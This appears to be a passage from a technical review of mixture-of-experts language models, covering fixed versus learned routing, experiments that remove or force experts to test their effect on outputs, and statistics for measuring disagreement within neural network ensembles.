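With four or eight experts, a fixed random router did about as well as a learned one, but a router that changed constantly did worse than having no experts. Most of the results come from single training runs, but the gap between fixed and changing routers is far too large to be explained by variation between runs.

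An arbitrary division of inputs can let a layer store more, as long as the division stays the same. Suppose that a fixed router sends nouns beginning with A to M to expert 1 and all others to expert 2. A noun's first letter has nothing to do with grammatical number, but expert 1 now has to learn irregular plurals such as "children" and "mice", while expert 2 learns "teeth" and "women". Each expert stores half of the exceptions, which leaves room for the layer to store more. If the router changed at every step, both experts would receive all the nouns and have to learn the same exceptions, so the second expert would add little.

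These two experts are thoroughly specialised by any measure based on the tokens they receive, but both use the ending rule for regular nouns. The network has divided what it memorises between them while using the same procedure in both, and a routing record would look the same if the procedures differed.

A frozen router like the one Fan and colleagues used leaves the network even more freedom than alphabetical routing does, because its choice depends on the hidden state. The rest of the network can learn to move a token's hidden state across the router's fixed boundary, towards an expert that handles the token better. Mohamud and colleagues found signs of this in a design with no router matrix, where a layer with eight experts used eight of the numbers in the hidden state directly as the experts' scores. After training, those eight numbers separated tokens by expert much more clearly than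 eight others chosen at random.

Routing therefore responds to the geometry of hidden states, but training can also arrange that geometry to suit the router. The resulting experts also received recognisably different kinds of token. One received many punctuation marks and spaces, while others received mainly whole words or word endings. A tidy list of tokens for each expert is not a sign that a learned router discovered how the task divides.

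Arbitrary routing did less well in the experiments with 1,024 experts. Ternovtsii and Bilak emphasise that the fixed random router raised perplexity by only 1.1 points, and a fixed formula that ignored the text's content by only 2.1. But both did worse than a dense network with the same computation per token, so the experts brought no benefit without learned routing. A standard linear router with more parameters reached a perplexity of 32.76, which further widens the gap between learned and fixed routing. Learned routing may matter more when a layer has many tiny experts, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to establish that.

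Learned routers are also not close to the best possible. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) reports that their choices are good for tokens the model predicts confidently but uninformative for uncertain ones. In their eight-language test, Falke and colleagues built a reference router that sent about half of the tokens, those most typical of one language, to experts reserved for that language. It outperformed every learned router they tried. Sending every token to its language's experts did worse than learned routing, because digits, punctuation and names occur in every language. The choice of division can therefore affect quality, even though a small model gets most of the benefit from an arbitrary one. Researchers could estimate how much of a specialisation score reflects a learned division by training a second model with a frozen router on the same data and computing the same score for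 both.

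## Does changing the route change the output?

An expert can process a token just as another expert would have. If a model's experts are still identical copies of one network, the router might divide tokens cleanly by topic, but swapping two experts wouldn't change any output. To learn whether an expert contributes anything distinctive, researchers have to change the route and measure the effect on the output.

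Usage statistics are a poor substitute for removing an expert and measuring the effect, even in fully trained models. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested four such statistics in five layers each of OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. For each of 200 tokens, they ranked the active experts by a statistic such as overall frequency of use or average routing weight. They removed the highest-ranked expert, measured how much worse the model predicted the next token, and then did the same with the lowest-ranked one. If the statistic indicated importance, removing the highest-ranked expert should have worsened the prediction more. None of the 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model showed a reliable difference.

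Changing the route can have little effect on the output partly because experts are redundant. In the early and middle layers of OLMoE that were tested, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats, a rise in perplexity of under 9%. In the last layer, it raised the loss by 0.431 nats, a 54% rise in perplexity. The samples were too small to exclude weak effects, and the test compared only experts that the router had already selected for the same token. It therefore doesn't show whether an expert selected more often for religious text matters more for predicting that text than for predicting other text.

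### Random and substituted routes

Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*. They built V-MoE, an image classifier whose tokens are small square patches of a picture. After training, they replaced one learned router at a time with a random one. Performance held up for most layers but fell sharply for the last two MoE layers. It also fell quickly when they randomised the first layer, then the first two, and so on. They concluded that the paths in a trained model are far from meaningless.

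These experts were trained with one router and then received patches chosen by another, whereas the frozen routers in the previous section stayed the same throughout training. The random routers also produced unusual routing weights, which could have caused some of the damage. But when Riquelme and colleagues kept the learned weights and shuffled them among the experts, the results were even worse.

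A layer can tolerate random routing even if its experts aren't interchangeable, because a wrong contribution from one layer leaves the rest of the hidden state intact and later layers may compensate.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, found a similar pattern in language. They shuffled the router scores in some or all layers of OLMoE models and then restored the original routes. Restoring the routes recovered 12.5 to 14.8 percentage points of accuracy on multiple-choice science questions when four layers were shuffled, and 26.6 to 32.8 points when all layers were shuffled. It had no reliable effect when only one layer was shuffled.

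Less drastic changes to the route can have little effect on the output. Wang and colleagues mainly studied merged models, which combine the parameters of several specialised versions of one model. Merging changed the set of selected experts in 27% to 54% of cases. They then gave the same hidden state to the old and new selections, drawing both from the same pool of experts. The summed outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.98, although the individual experts that were added and those that were dropped produced nearly unrelated vectors. Random selections with the same overlap and routing weights scored 0.11 to 0.15 lower. Two quite different routes can therefore add almost the same vector to the hidden state. Restoring the old routes also did not reliably improve accuracy.

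The effect of a substitution also varies greatly between tokens. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* compares the normal selection of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B's last layer with 32 alternatives of the same size, scoring each by the probability it gives to the next token of a correct solution to a math problem. For 79% of tokens, the alternatives gave an average probability above 90%, and the best selection improved on the normal one by only 0.2 percentage points. For the hardest 7%, the best selection raised the probability from 40% to 61%. Both gaps are inflated because the best of the 33 selections is picked after seeing the results. The grouping is also partly circular, since a token counts as easy only if most selections predict it well. Still, an average over ordinary text could easily hide an effect confined to a few tokens.

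### What an intervention has to hold fixed

Suppose researchers force a model to route a neutral sentence through an expert associated with religion, and religious words become more likely. This would be evidence about the expert only if nothing else about the intervention could have caused the change.

To test whether routing changes the output, researchers have to keep the expert's input the same. If they edited the hidden state until the router selected a different expert, they would also change that expert's input, and the edit itself might favour religious words. Adding a number to the expert's router score instead changes the selection but not the hidden state. If researchers do this in many layers, the later layers receive different hidden states, but only because of the earlier substitutions.

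The routing weight is harder to hold fixed. Adding a bias $s$ to a score multiplies its exponential by $e^s$. If the expert would have had a share $w$ of the weight among the selected experts, its new share is

$$w' = \frac{w\,e^{s}}{1 - w + w\,e^{s}}$$

A bias of 8 raises a target expert's share from 0.01 to 0.97, leaving 0.03 for the other selected experts combined. Any resulting change in the output might therefore come from nearly removing those experts rather than from promoting the target. Forcing in a different expert at the same weight controls for this.

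The comparison expert should also be used about as often as the target and have an output vector of similar length. A frequently used expert has trained on more tokens, and removing it affects more of the text. An expert with a longer output vector moves the hidden state further, whatever the direction. If a comparison expert that matches the target on these properties doesn't make religious words more likely, the effect probably depends on what the target computes. The earlier experiment on the standing committee had no such comparison, and the trigger-word test by Herbst and colleagues calculated contributions without changing any routes.

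### Forcing a colon onto the path for clock times

Athmaram and colleagues used several of these controls to test whether whole expert paths influence Qwen3-30B-A3B's output. They defined a target path as the most common top expert at each layer for a set of example tokens. During generation, they added 8 to the scores of the experts on this path, usually in layers 16 to 31, and let the router choose the other seven experts as usual. As a control, they applied the same bias to a path of randomly chosen experts.

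Their first test used the colon, which Ye and colleagues had found takes different paths in different roles. In Python code, a colon after a variable name normally introduces a type, such as "int". Athmaram and colleagues forced this colon onto the path that colons take in clock times, in layers 8 to 39. Digits made up 8.7% of the characters without steering, 79.2% with it, and 1.8% on a random path. The ninefold increase over the unsteered model is a better measure of the effect than the 44-fold difference from the random path, which they emphasise, because the random path also suppressed digits.

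The forced path led the model to write outputs such as "188108824081" and "120,3,4,5,8", not times of day. Some of the effect came from the text itself, because once the model has written a digit, another becomes more likely. Steering only the first generated token raised the share of digits to 0.21, and steering the first four raised it to 0.60.

Topics had a weaker effect. Athmaram and colleagues built a religion path from Chinese words and measured its effect on English ones, so that the effect could not come from the path repeating its own tokens. On 60 neutral prompts, such as "Let me tell you about", English religion words became 7.1 times as likely as on a random path. The ratio was 12.4 for a second word list that was not used to build the path. The effect was also larger than that of any of 30 other random paths. But the probability of religion words rose only from 0.12% to 0.83%,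 and the model's text changed little. A money path made money words 3.6 times as likely, but they still made up only about 1% of the words the model wrote, no more than on a random path.

In a comparison of nine topics, changing the route had a strong effect for religion and money, a weak effect for law, and no reliable effect for medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion or time. Neither the rarity of a topic's words nor their distinctiveness explained the ranking.

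Some effects were also not specific to the path's topic. The nature path multiplied the odds of religion words by about five and lowered the odds of nature words. The religion path multiplied the odds of religion words by about 13, but those words seem unusually easy to promote. Comparing the paths only with random ones would not have revealed this.

The next table shows the tests of weight, frequency and output length. Each ratio is the probability of religion words when the religion experts are forced in, divided by the probability of those words under the comparison condition.

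| Weight of the religion experts | Comparison | First word list | Second word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | No steering | 0.95 | – |
| 0.55 | No steering | 3.45 | 2.91 (not significant) |
| 0.55 | Random experts | 3.91 | – |
| About 0.96 | Experts used equally often | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| About 0.96 | Experts with equally long outputs | 6.6 | 1.5 |

The matched comparisons are good evidence that the effect depends on which expert runs. However, each comparison matches only one property, so an expert both as common and as strong as the target might have had a more similar effect.

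The dependence on weight is a more serious limitation. In normal use, the top expert has a weight of about 0.42. Athmaram and colleagues tried to reproduce this weight, but the model rescales the weights after selection, which raised the intended 0.42 to 0.55 and an intended 0.125 to 0.27. The normal weight lies between one that had no effect and one that did, so it remains unclear whether these experts promote religion words in normal use.

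The results carried over poorly to other models. The religion path produced 3.2 times the random level in Qwen1.5-MoE, 1.3 times in OLMoE and 0.2 times in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that steering works where each topic has its own path, but their figures don't fit this explanation well. All six topics had their own paths in OLMoE, compared with three of six in Qwen1.5-MoE, where steering worked better.

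The colon test initially failed in OLMoE too. OLMoE doesn't rescale its routing weights to sum to one, so the bias increased their total from about 0.4 to 0.98. When Athmaram and colleagues kept the total at its normal level, the share of digits rose from 0.04 to 0.28, although only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. A failure to transfer can therefore be due to the intervention rather than the experts.

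They also ran the reverse test on Qwen3, removing one expert on the religion or clock-time path when the router had selected it naturally. This did no more damage than removing a matched expert from outside the path. The model may compensate for a single missing expert, and for clock times it already assigned its answer a probability of 99.98%, which left little room to detect a loss. These experiments show that a forced path can influence the output, but not that the model normally relies on that path, because nobody has yet removed a whole one.

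### Removing and rewriting single experts

Ternovtsii and Bilak published two results in April 2026 that seem to conflict. They first compared five routing designs. One sends each token to 12 experts at once, and another selects four experts in each of three successive steps, rescoring the experts after each step. The other three vary the number of steps by layer, use separate routing parameters for each step, or add a learned scale to the output. They trained each design with three seeds, and all 15 models reached a perplexity between 33.93 and 34.72. Every pair of designs was statistically equivalent to within about one point.

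All five designs use cosine similarity for routing, so their results don't show that every router works equally well. An ordinary linear router performed better in the same experiments, mostly because it had more parameters. A cosine router with as many parameters as the linear one reached 33.14, which closed two thirds of the gap.

A companion paper, *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, reports interventions on individual experts in these models. Each expert is a single neuron that responds to one direction in the hidden state and writes in another. The paper uses the logit lens to list the words each expert promotes. About 15% of the experts promoted words with a clear theme, such as "before", "after" and "prior", while 65% were mixed.

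They then blocked one expert for each of four word classes. In a separate test, they replaced the output direction of an expert for place names. The table shows how much the probability of the word class changed on relevant prompts.

| Intervention | Word class | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Block one expert | Time words | −33.7% |
| Block one expert | Place names | −23.2% |
| Block one expert | Numbers | 0.0% |
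| Block one expert | Connectives such as "moreover" | −0.4% |
| Rewrite one expert | Place names | −45.8% |

Rewriting the expert for place names had no effect on unrelated prompts. The results for numbers and connectives were near zero because the router rarely selected those experts on the test prompts, so these results don't show that the experts have no function when they run.

The same explanation undermines the control. Blocking one random expert changed nothing, but only about a dozen of a layer's 1,024 experts run on each token, so a random expert would be inactive about 99% of the time. Ternovtsii and Bilak don't report choosing random experts that are used as often as the time expert. To show that the time expert is special, they would need to block another expert that was active on the same prompts with a similar weight.

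They also steered tokens towards the time expert on 44 prompts, including unrelated ones such as "The recipe calls for". The probability of time words rose on 98% of the prompts, by a median of 321%. Steering is less precise than blocking because it shifts the token's position in the space where the router compares it with all the experts. This changes the scores of every expert in the layer, so the time expert may not be responsible for the entire effect.

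Ternovtsii and Bilak controlled for word frequency in one of their routing tests. Grammatical words like "the" are also the most common words, so an expert that seems to specialise in grammar may simply be receiving frequent words. The test used 15 pairs, each with one grammatical word and one content word of similar frequency. The router separated the two classes in every layer, so frequency alone cannot explain the division. Because the test examined routing and not output, it doesn't show that the experts treat the two classes differently.

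A trained network can depend on a particular expert even if a different division of the work among experts would have performed equally well. In the earlier example of a layer that divides nouns alphabetically, the second expert stores irregular plurals such as "teeth" and "women". Removing it would make the network fail on those words, although training could have stored them in another expert.

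The models in both papers were trained on Wikipedia text and have 76 to 84 million parameters, nearly 400 times fewer than Qwen3-30B-A3B. An expert that can write in only one direction must also have a narrower effect than one with many neurons. The size of these effects in a large model is therefore hard to predict.

### Has anyone isolated a whole mode?

The best-controlled of these experiments show that which expert the model uses can affect the output, beyond the effects of the expert's weight and how often the model uses it. They don't show that an expert is a separate computational mode. In the alphabetical example, both experts apply the same rule to regular nouns, so removing one would impair the model's handling of particular words without removing a separate procedure.

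A mode might also involve many experts. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested groups of 16 experts in Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters. Before removing any experts, they chose six groups, one that the router favoured for each of Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning. A group counted as a module if removing it did more damage than removing 16 random experts, and if removing it did no more than a third as much damage to any related category as to its own.

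Only the Arabic group passed the stricter statistical rule. Removing it raised the loss by 1.80 nats on Arabic and by 0.43 on English, the worst affected of the other languages. The Spanish group seemed separate on one set of texts, but on another, removing it also hurt performance on Arabic. The mathematics group looked separate when measured by the probability of a correct solution, but not by accuracy on tasks.

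The groups may have been too crude to reveal more modules. Salomone and colleagues seem to have used the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, although experts with the same number in different layers don't correspond to each other. A group chosen this way would mix relevant experts with irrelevant ones. Even the Arabic group might contain mainly Arabic vocabulary rather than a separate way of processing language.

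Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, asked models the same factual question in many languages. In each layer, they chose experts that had more weight in the languages where the answer was correct. Removing these experts, about 20 out of 5,760 in GLM-4.5-Air, eliminated 48% of the correct answers. Removing random sets of the same size eliminated 5%, and removing the experts identified for a different question eliminated 7%. Neither control set was matched for the experts' weight on the question being asked, so part of the difference may come from removing active experts instead of inactive ones.

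Raising the scores of the identified experts did not help the models answer in more languages, perhaps because the hidden state lacked information that those experts needed. The result for clock times was the opposite, since forcing a path changed the output but removing one of its experts had no reliable effect. Evidence for a mode would be stronger if removing a group of experts disrupted one procedure and forcing the same group onto other inputs made the model apply that procedure to them.

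The test would also have to distinguish a path that carries out a procedure from one that only makes certain words more likely. The noun network from the beginning could provide such a test if it used different experts for its two rules. Forcing "these sheep" onto the path for the ending rule should change the answer from plural to singular, because "sheep" doesn't end in s. Forcing "these dogs" onto the same path should leave the answer plural. If both answers became singular, the path would only be promoting an output, as the clock-time path promoted digits.

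## How is ensemble disagreement turned into a number?

Each ensemble member gives a complete answer, so to measure disagreement we only have to run the members on the same inputs and compare their outputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls a classifier's list of probabilities its soft prediction and the most probable label its hard prediction. If one member gives "plural" a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.49, their soft predictions are almost identical but their hard predictions are opposite.

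### Counting different labels

The simplest statistic is the share of $n$ inputs on which two members' hard predictions differ:

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_1(x_i) \neq \hat y_2(x_i)\big]$$

The share of inputs on which two members differ, $d$, depends heavily on their accuracy. With only two possible labels, one member must be wrong wherever the two differ. Two members that are each 90% accurate can differ on at most 20% of inputs, while two that are each 60% accurate can differ on up to 80%. A common adjustment divides $d$ by the members' error rate.

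Another is to compare $d$ with the disagreement expected by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, do this with a measure called error consistency. It uses Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between human raters, but applies it to whether each answer is right or wrong. Let $c_{\text{obs}}$ be the share of items that both members get right or both get wrong. If members with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ made their errors independently, the expected share would be

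$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

and kappa is the excess over this, as a fraction of the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

With two labels, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is $1-d$, so kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. The table shows all three statistics for two pairs of members on a two-label task.

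| | Two members with 90% accuracy | Two members with 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 87% | 52% |
| Both wrong | 7% | 32% |
| Labels differ | 6% | 16% |
| Labels differ, divided by error rate | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Difference expected by chance | 18% | 48% |
| Kappa | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The less accurate pair disagrees on more examples, but its disagreement is lower when divided by its error rate. Kappa is two thirds for both pairs. Dividing by the error rate doesn't remove the effect of accuracy, because if errors were independent, the ratio of disagreement to error rate would be 1.8 at 90% accuracy and 1.2 at 60%.

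In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa, for two members of equal accuracy, as the probability that one copies the other's answer instead of answering independently. Both pairs in the table behave as if one member copied two thirds of its answers from the other, which leaves a third of the disagreement expected by chance (6% out of 18%, and 16% out of 48%).

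Other corrections can rank the same pairs differently. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception*, list several, including the Q statistic. If $r$ is the number of items both members get right, $w$ the number both get wrong, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ the numbers that only the first or only the second gets right, then

$$Q = \frac{r w - u_1 u_2}{r w + u_1 u_2}$$

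This is 0.97 for the 90% pair and 0.93 for the 60% pair, so the more accurate members look slightly more alike. The ordinary correlation between the two lists of right and wrong answers equals kappa when both members are equally accurate.

### What can still distort kappa

Kappa is harder to interpret when members differ in accuracy. A member with 90% accuracy and one with 60% must differ in correctness on at least 30% of items, so their kappa cannot exceed 0.29, even if the weaker member repeats every mistake of the stronger one. If exactly one member is perfect, kappa is zero, and if both are, it is undefined. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing classifiers of similar accuracy. They also found that kappa is noisy. When they repeatedly resampled the test items and recomputed kappa, the 95% confidence interval spanned about 0.2 even with 400 items, and it was wider for very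 accurate classifiers, which make few errors to compare.

A positive kappa also doesn't require similar procedures. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) rewrites kappa as a covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. For two members whose correctness on each item is $m_1$ and $m_2$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong), the same algebra gives

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(m_1, m_2)}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

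Kappa is therefore positive whenever both members tend to fail on the same items, for whatever reason. Suppose that 80% of items are so easy that any method gets them right, and the rest are so hard that both members guess. Each member is then 90% accurate, they differ on 10% of items, and kappa is 0.44, even though the members share nothing except which items are hard. Wrong labels in the test set can also raise kappa, because two members that both give the true answer to a mislabeled item are counted as making the same error.

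Two systems can agree on every output and still use different procedures. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two different sorting algorithms, which always produce the same sorted list. They regard consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use the same strategy.

### Counting the same mistake

When a task has more than two possible answers, two members can both be wrong in different ways. Error consistency counts this as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA to avoid this. Its observed agreement is the probability that two answers would match if each were drawn at random from one model's soft prediction:

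$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\sum_{o} p_1(o \mid x)\,p_2(o \mid x)$$

where $o$ runs over the answer options. The chance level assumes that each model gives the correct option its average probability, $\bar a_1$ or $\bar a_2$, and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones. If every question has $K$ options,

$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}} = \bar a_1 \bar a_2 + \frac{(1-\bar a_1)(1-\bar a_2)}{K-1}$$

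CAPA then uses the same formula as kappa.

Suppose the 60% pair from the table answers four-option questions, with both still right on 52% and both wrong on 32%. Error consistency remains 0.67 whatever wrong answers they choose. CAPA, computed from hard predictions that give each chosen option a probability of 1, is 0.73 if they choose the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, 0.36 if their wrong answers match only by chance, and 0.18 if they never match. A shared wrong answer is better evidence of a shared procedure than a shared failure is, although a misleading option may also lead many different methods to the same wrong answer.

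With soft predictions, CAPA can be zero even for identical models. Suppose two identical models give the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on every two-option question. An answer drawn from one matches an answer drawn from the other with a probability of $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and the chance level is also 0.82, so CAPA is zero. CAPA measures whether models are confident on the same questions rather than whether they give the same probabilities. A divergence between the two soft predictions would correctly show no difference here, but Goel and colleagues note that divergences are not corrected for accuracy, so accurate models look similar just because both put most of their probability on the right answers.

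### What an average over pairs leaves out

Researchers often summarise an ensemble of more than two members by averaging a statistic over all pairs. Two ensembles can have the same value for every pair and still behave differently as groups. The table shows two ensembles of three members each on a two-label task.

| Number of members wrong on an item | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 78% |
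| One | 6% | 18% |
| Two | 12% | 0% |
| Three | 0% | 4% |

In both ensembles, every member is 90% accurate, every pair differs on 12% of items, and every kappa is one third. But a majority vote is wrong on 12% of items in ensemble A, which is worse than any single member, and on only 4% in ensemble B. This is because two members tend to be wrong together in A and outvote the correct one, while in B either one member is wrong or all three are.

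Goel and colleagues extend CAPA to more than two models by averaging over pairs, so it gives both ensembles the same value. A measure designed for whole groups can also fail to distinguish them. Liu and colleagues describe one based on how evenly the members split between right and wrong on each item. With three members, it reduces to the share of items on which they are not unanimous, which is 18% in both ensembles. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, proved that when the score is the share of wrong answers, no measure that ignores the correct labels can determine how much combining the members helps. Reporting how many members are wrong on each item, as in the table, supplies the missing information.

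An average can also hide separate groups. Suppose six networks form two groups of three, where networks in the same group never disagree and networks in different groups disagree on 10% of inputs. The average over all 15 pairs is 6%, the same as if every pair disagreed on 6% of inputs. Two groups would suggest that training tends to reach one of two solutions, which would come much closer to suggesting distinct procedures than evenly spread disagreement would. Researchers should publish the pairwise values alongside the average, because they reveal the groups.

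### Splitting the entropy of the averaged prediction

Soft predictions allow a measure for any number of members at once. It starts from the ensemble's averaged prediction, $\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m$, whose entropy is

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p(c)\log_2 \bar p(c) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_c p_m(c) \log_2 \bar p(c)$$

The second step replaces the first $\bar p(c)$ by its definition. For each member, $-\log_2 \bar p(c)$ can be written as $-\log_2 p_m(c) + \log_2 \frac{p_m(c)}{\bar p(c)}$. Substituting this splits the entropy into two parts:

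$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{mean member entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m \parallel \bar p)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The disagreement term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each member's prediction to the mean prediction. It is also the mutual information between the identity of a randomly chosen member and a label drawn from that member's prediction, which is how much information the label carries about which member it came from. This formula was used earlier to measure how much expert use depends on the domain, with domains in place of members. For two members, the term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) uses it as a measure of ensemble diversity, and other papers call it BALD, after a method for choosing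 which examples to label.

The table shows the split for several sets of members on a two-label task.

| Members' probabilities of "plural" | Total entropy (bits) | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 from all five | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same total, as do the last two, but the disagreement differs within each pair. Members that output 0.9 and 0.1 give definite predictions that conflict, while members that both output 0.5 give no definite prediction and do not conflict.

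The disagreement term is an average of divergences, so it can never be negative. It also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of labels or the number of members, whichever is smaller, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) note in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. Two members can therefore disagree by at most 1 bit, even on a task with a thousand labels. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) discusses an alternative that averages the divergence over pairs of members. This average has no upper limit, and a single member that gives almost no probability to another's preferred label can dominate it.

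### How disagreement reduces error

Krogh and Vedelsby's identity for numerical predictions connects disagreement to error. Let the members predict $f_1, \dots, f_M$, let $\bar f$ be their average, and let $y$ be the correct value. Each member's squared error can be expanded around the average:

$$(f_m - y)^2 = (f_m - \bar f)^2 + 2(f_m - \bar f)(\bar f - y) + (\bar f - y)^2$$

Averaging over members removes the middle term, because the differences $f_m - \bar f$ sum to zero. Rearranging gives

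$$(\bar f - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (f_m - \bar f)^2$$

If two members predict 4 and 8 and the correct value is 5, their squared errors are 1 and 9, with an average of 5. The ensemble predicts 6, so its squared error is 1, the same as the better member's. The disagreement is the average member error minus the ensemble's error, which is 4. It would still be 4 if the correct value were 20, although the ensemble's error would then be 196. Disagreement therefore determines how much the ensemble improves on the average member error, but not how accurate the ensemble is.

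Wood and colleagues derived the corresponding identity for cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. It requires combining the members by a normalised geometric mean:

$$q(c) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_m p_m(c)^{1/M}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms shows that the ensemble's loss is the members' average loss plus $\log Z$. The average divergence from $q$ to the members works out to exactly $-\log Z$, so

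$$-\log q(y) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \log p_m(y) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p_m)$$

For the members that give 0.9 and 0.1, the average loss is 1.74 bits and the ensemble's loss is 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0.74 bits. The entropy split gave 0.53 bits for the same two members because it measures the divergence in the other direction, from members to average. The two measures are nearly equal when the members' predictions are similar. For members that give 0.6 and 0.4, both are 0.029 bits.

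Deep ensembles usually average probabilities instead, and this identity doesn't hold for them. The averaged prediction's loss is still no greater than the members' average loss, but the size of the improvement depends on the correct label. If two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to "plural", averaging reduces the loss by 0.06 bits when the noun is plural and by 0.42 bits when it is singular, so no statistic computed from the predictions alone can equal the improvement in both cases.

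An ensemble whose members disagree less can still have lower loss. In one of Wood and colleagues' experiments, ensembles of larger networks disagreed less about handwritten digits than ensembles of small networks, but had lower ensemble loss. Each larger network was more accurate, so in the identity, the reduction in average loss was greater than the reduction in diversity.

### How the number of members changes the result

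A small ensemble tends to understate disagreement, because its average is pulled towards the few members it contains. If independent members' predictions have variance $\sigma^2$ across all possible training runs, the expected disagreement in the squared-error identity is

$$\frac{M-1}{M}\,\sigma^2$$

On average, the measured variance is half of the full variance with two members, 80% with five and 90% with ten. An ensemble of ten would seem about 12% more diverse than one of five, even if the training runs were equally varied. Averaging disagreement over pairs of members avoids this bias because every pair has the same expected disagreement, but the average is noisier when there are few pairs.

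*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) corrects for ensemble size by multiplying the value by $M/(M-1)$, which doubles it for two members. The paper also applies this correction to the entropy-based term, where it is only approximate. Suppose half of all training runs produce a network certain of "plural" and half produce one certain of "singular", so the true value is 1 bit. Ensembles of five would average 0.83 bits, and the correction would raise this to 1.04. Christensen and colleagues instead use the jackknife, which recomputes the statistic with each member left out and extrapolates from the change.

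Christensen and colleagues found another problem, which neither correction solves. In a small ensemble, the mean entropy and the disagreement cannot vary independently. With two labels, two members that are both certain have a disagreement of 0 bits if they choose the same label and 1 bit if they don't. A disagreement of 0.2 bits requires a mean entropy of at least about 0.47 bits. When such an ensemble has very little total uncertainty, the disagreement has to be smaller than the mean entropy.

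This makes it difficult to compare confident networks with uncertain ones. In Christensen and colleagues' tests with image classifiers of 4 to 41 million parameters, disagreement fell to about 20% of the total entropy in the largest ones. They attribute part of the fall to this constraint, since larger networks are more confident. Adding members weakens the constraint, because one dissenting member changes the average less in an ensemble of ten than in an ensemble of two. Without the added members, a decline in disagreement could be mistaken for evidence that large networks converge on one solution, when it partly reflects their confidence.

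### Is the disagreement term "epistemic uncertainty"?

Many papers call the mean member entropy aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement term epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, like the result of a coin toss, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and should shrink as the data grow. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the usual reasoning: if every member spreads its probability over several answers, the answer is probably ambiguous, but if members put high probability on different answers, the data did not determine which is right.

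This reading assumes that the members represent the full range of solutions compatible with the data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the mutual information is a Bayesian quantity, defined only if the network's parameters are treated as random. The members would then be samples from the probability distribution of the parameters given the data, but networks trained from several random seeds are not guaranteed to follow this distribution.

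Measured disagreement also depends on what counts as a member of the ensemble. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) compares random forests, each of which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Forests with more trees disagree less with each other, because the averaging hides differences between the trees. Treating whole forests as members would therefore make the uncertainty seem to vanish even though the data had not changed. The paper suggests that large networks may average internally in a similar way.

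Disagreement can also miss epistemic uncertainty that all members share. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that a language model that ignores context and always predicts the overall frequency of each word can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often words occur. Several such models would agree almost completely, so nearly all their uncertainty would count as aleatoric, even though a model that used the context could remove much of it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues therefore treat disagreement as only the visible part of epistemic uncertainty. The invisible part includes errors that all members make because of the limits of their architecture.

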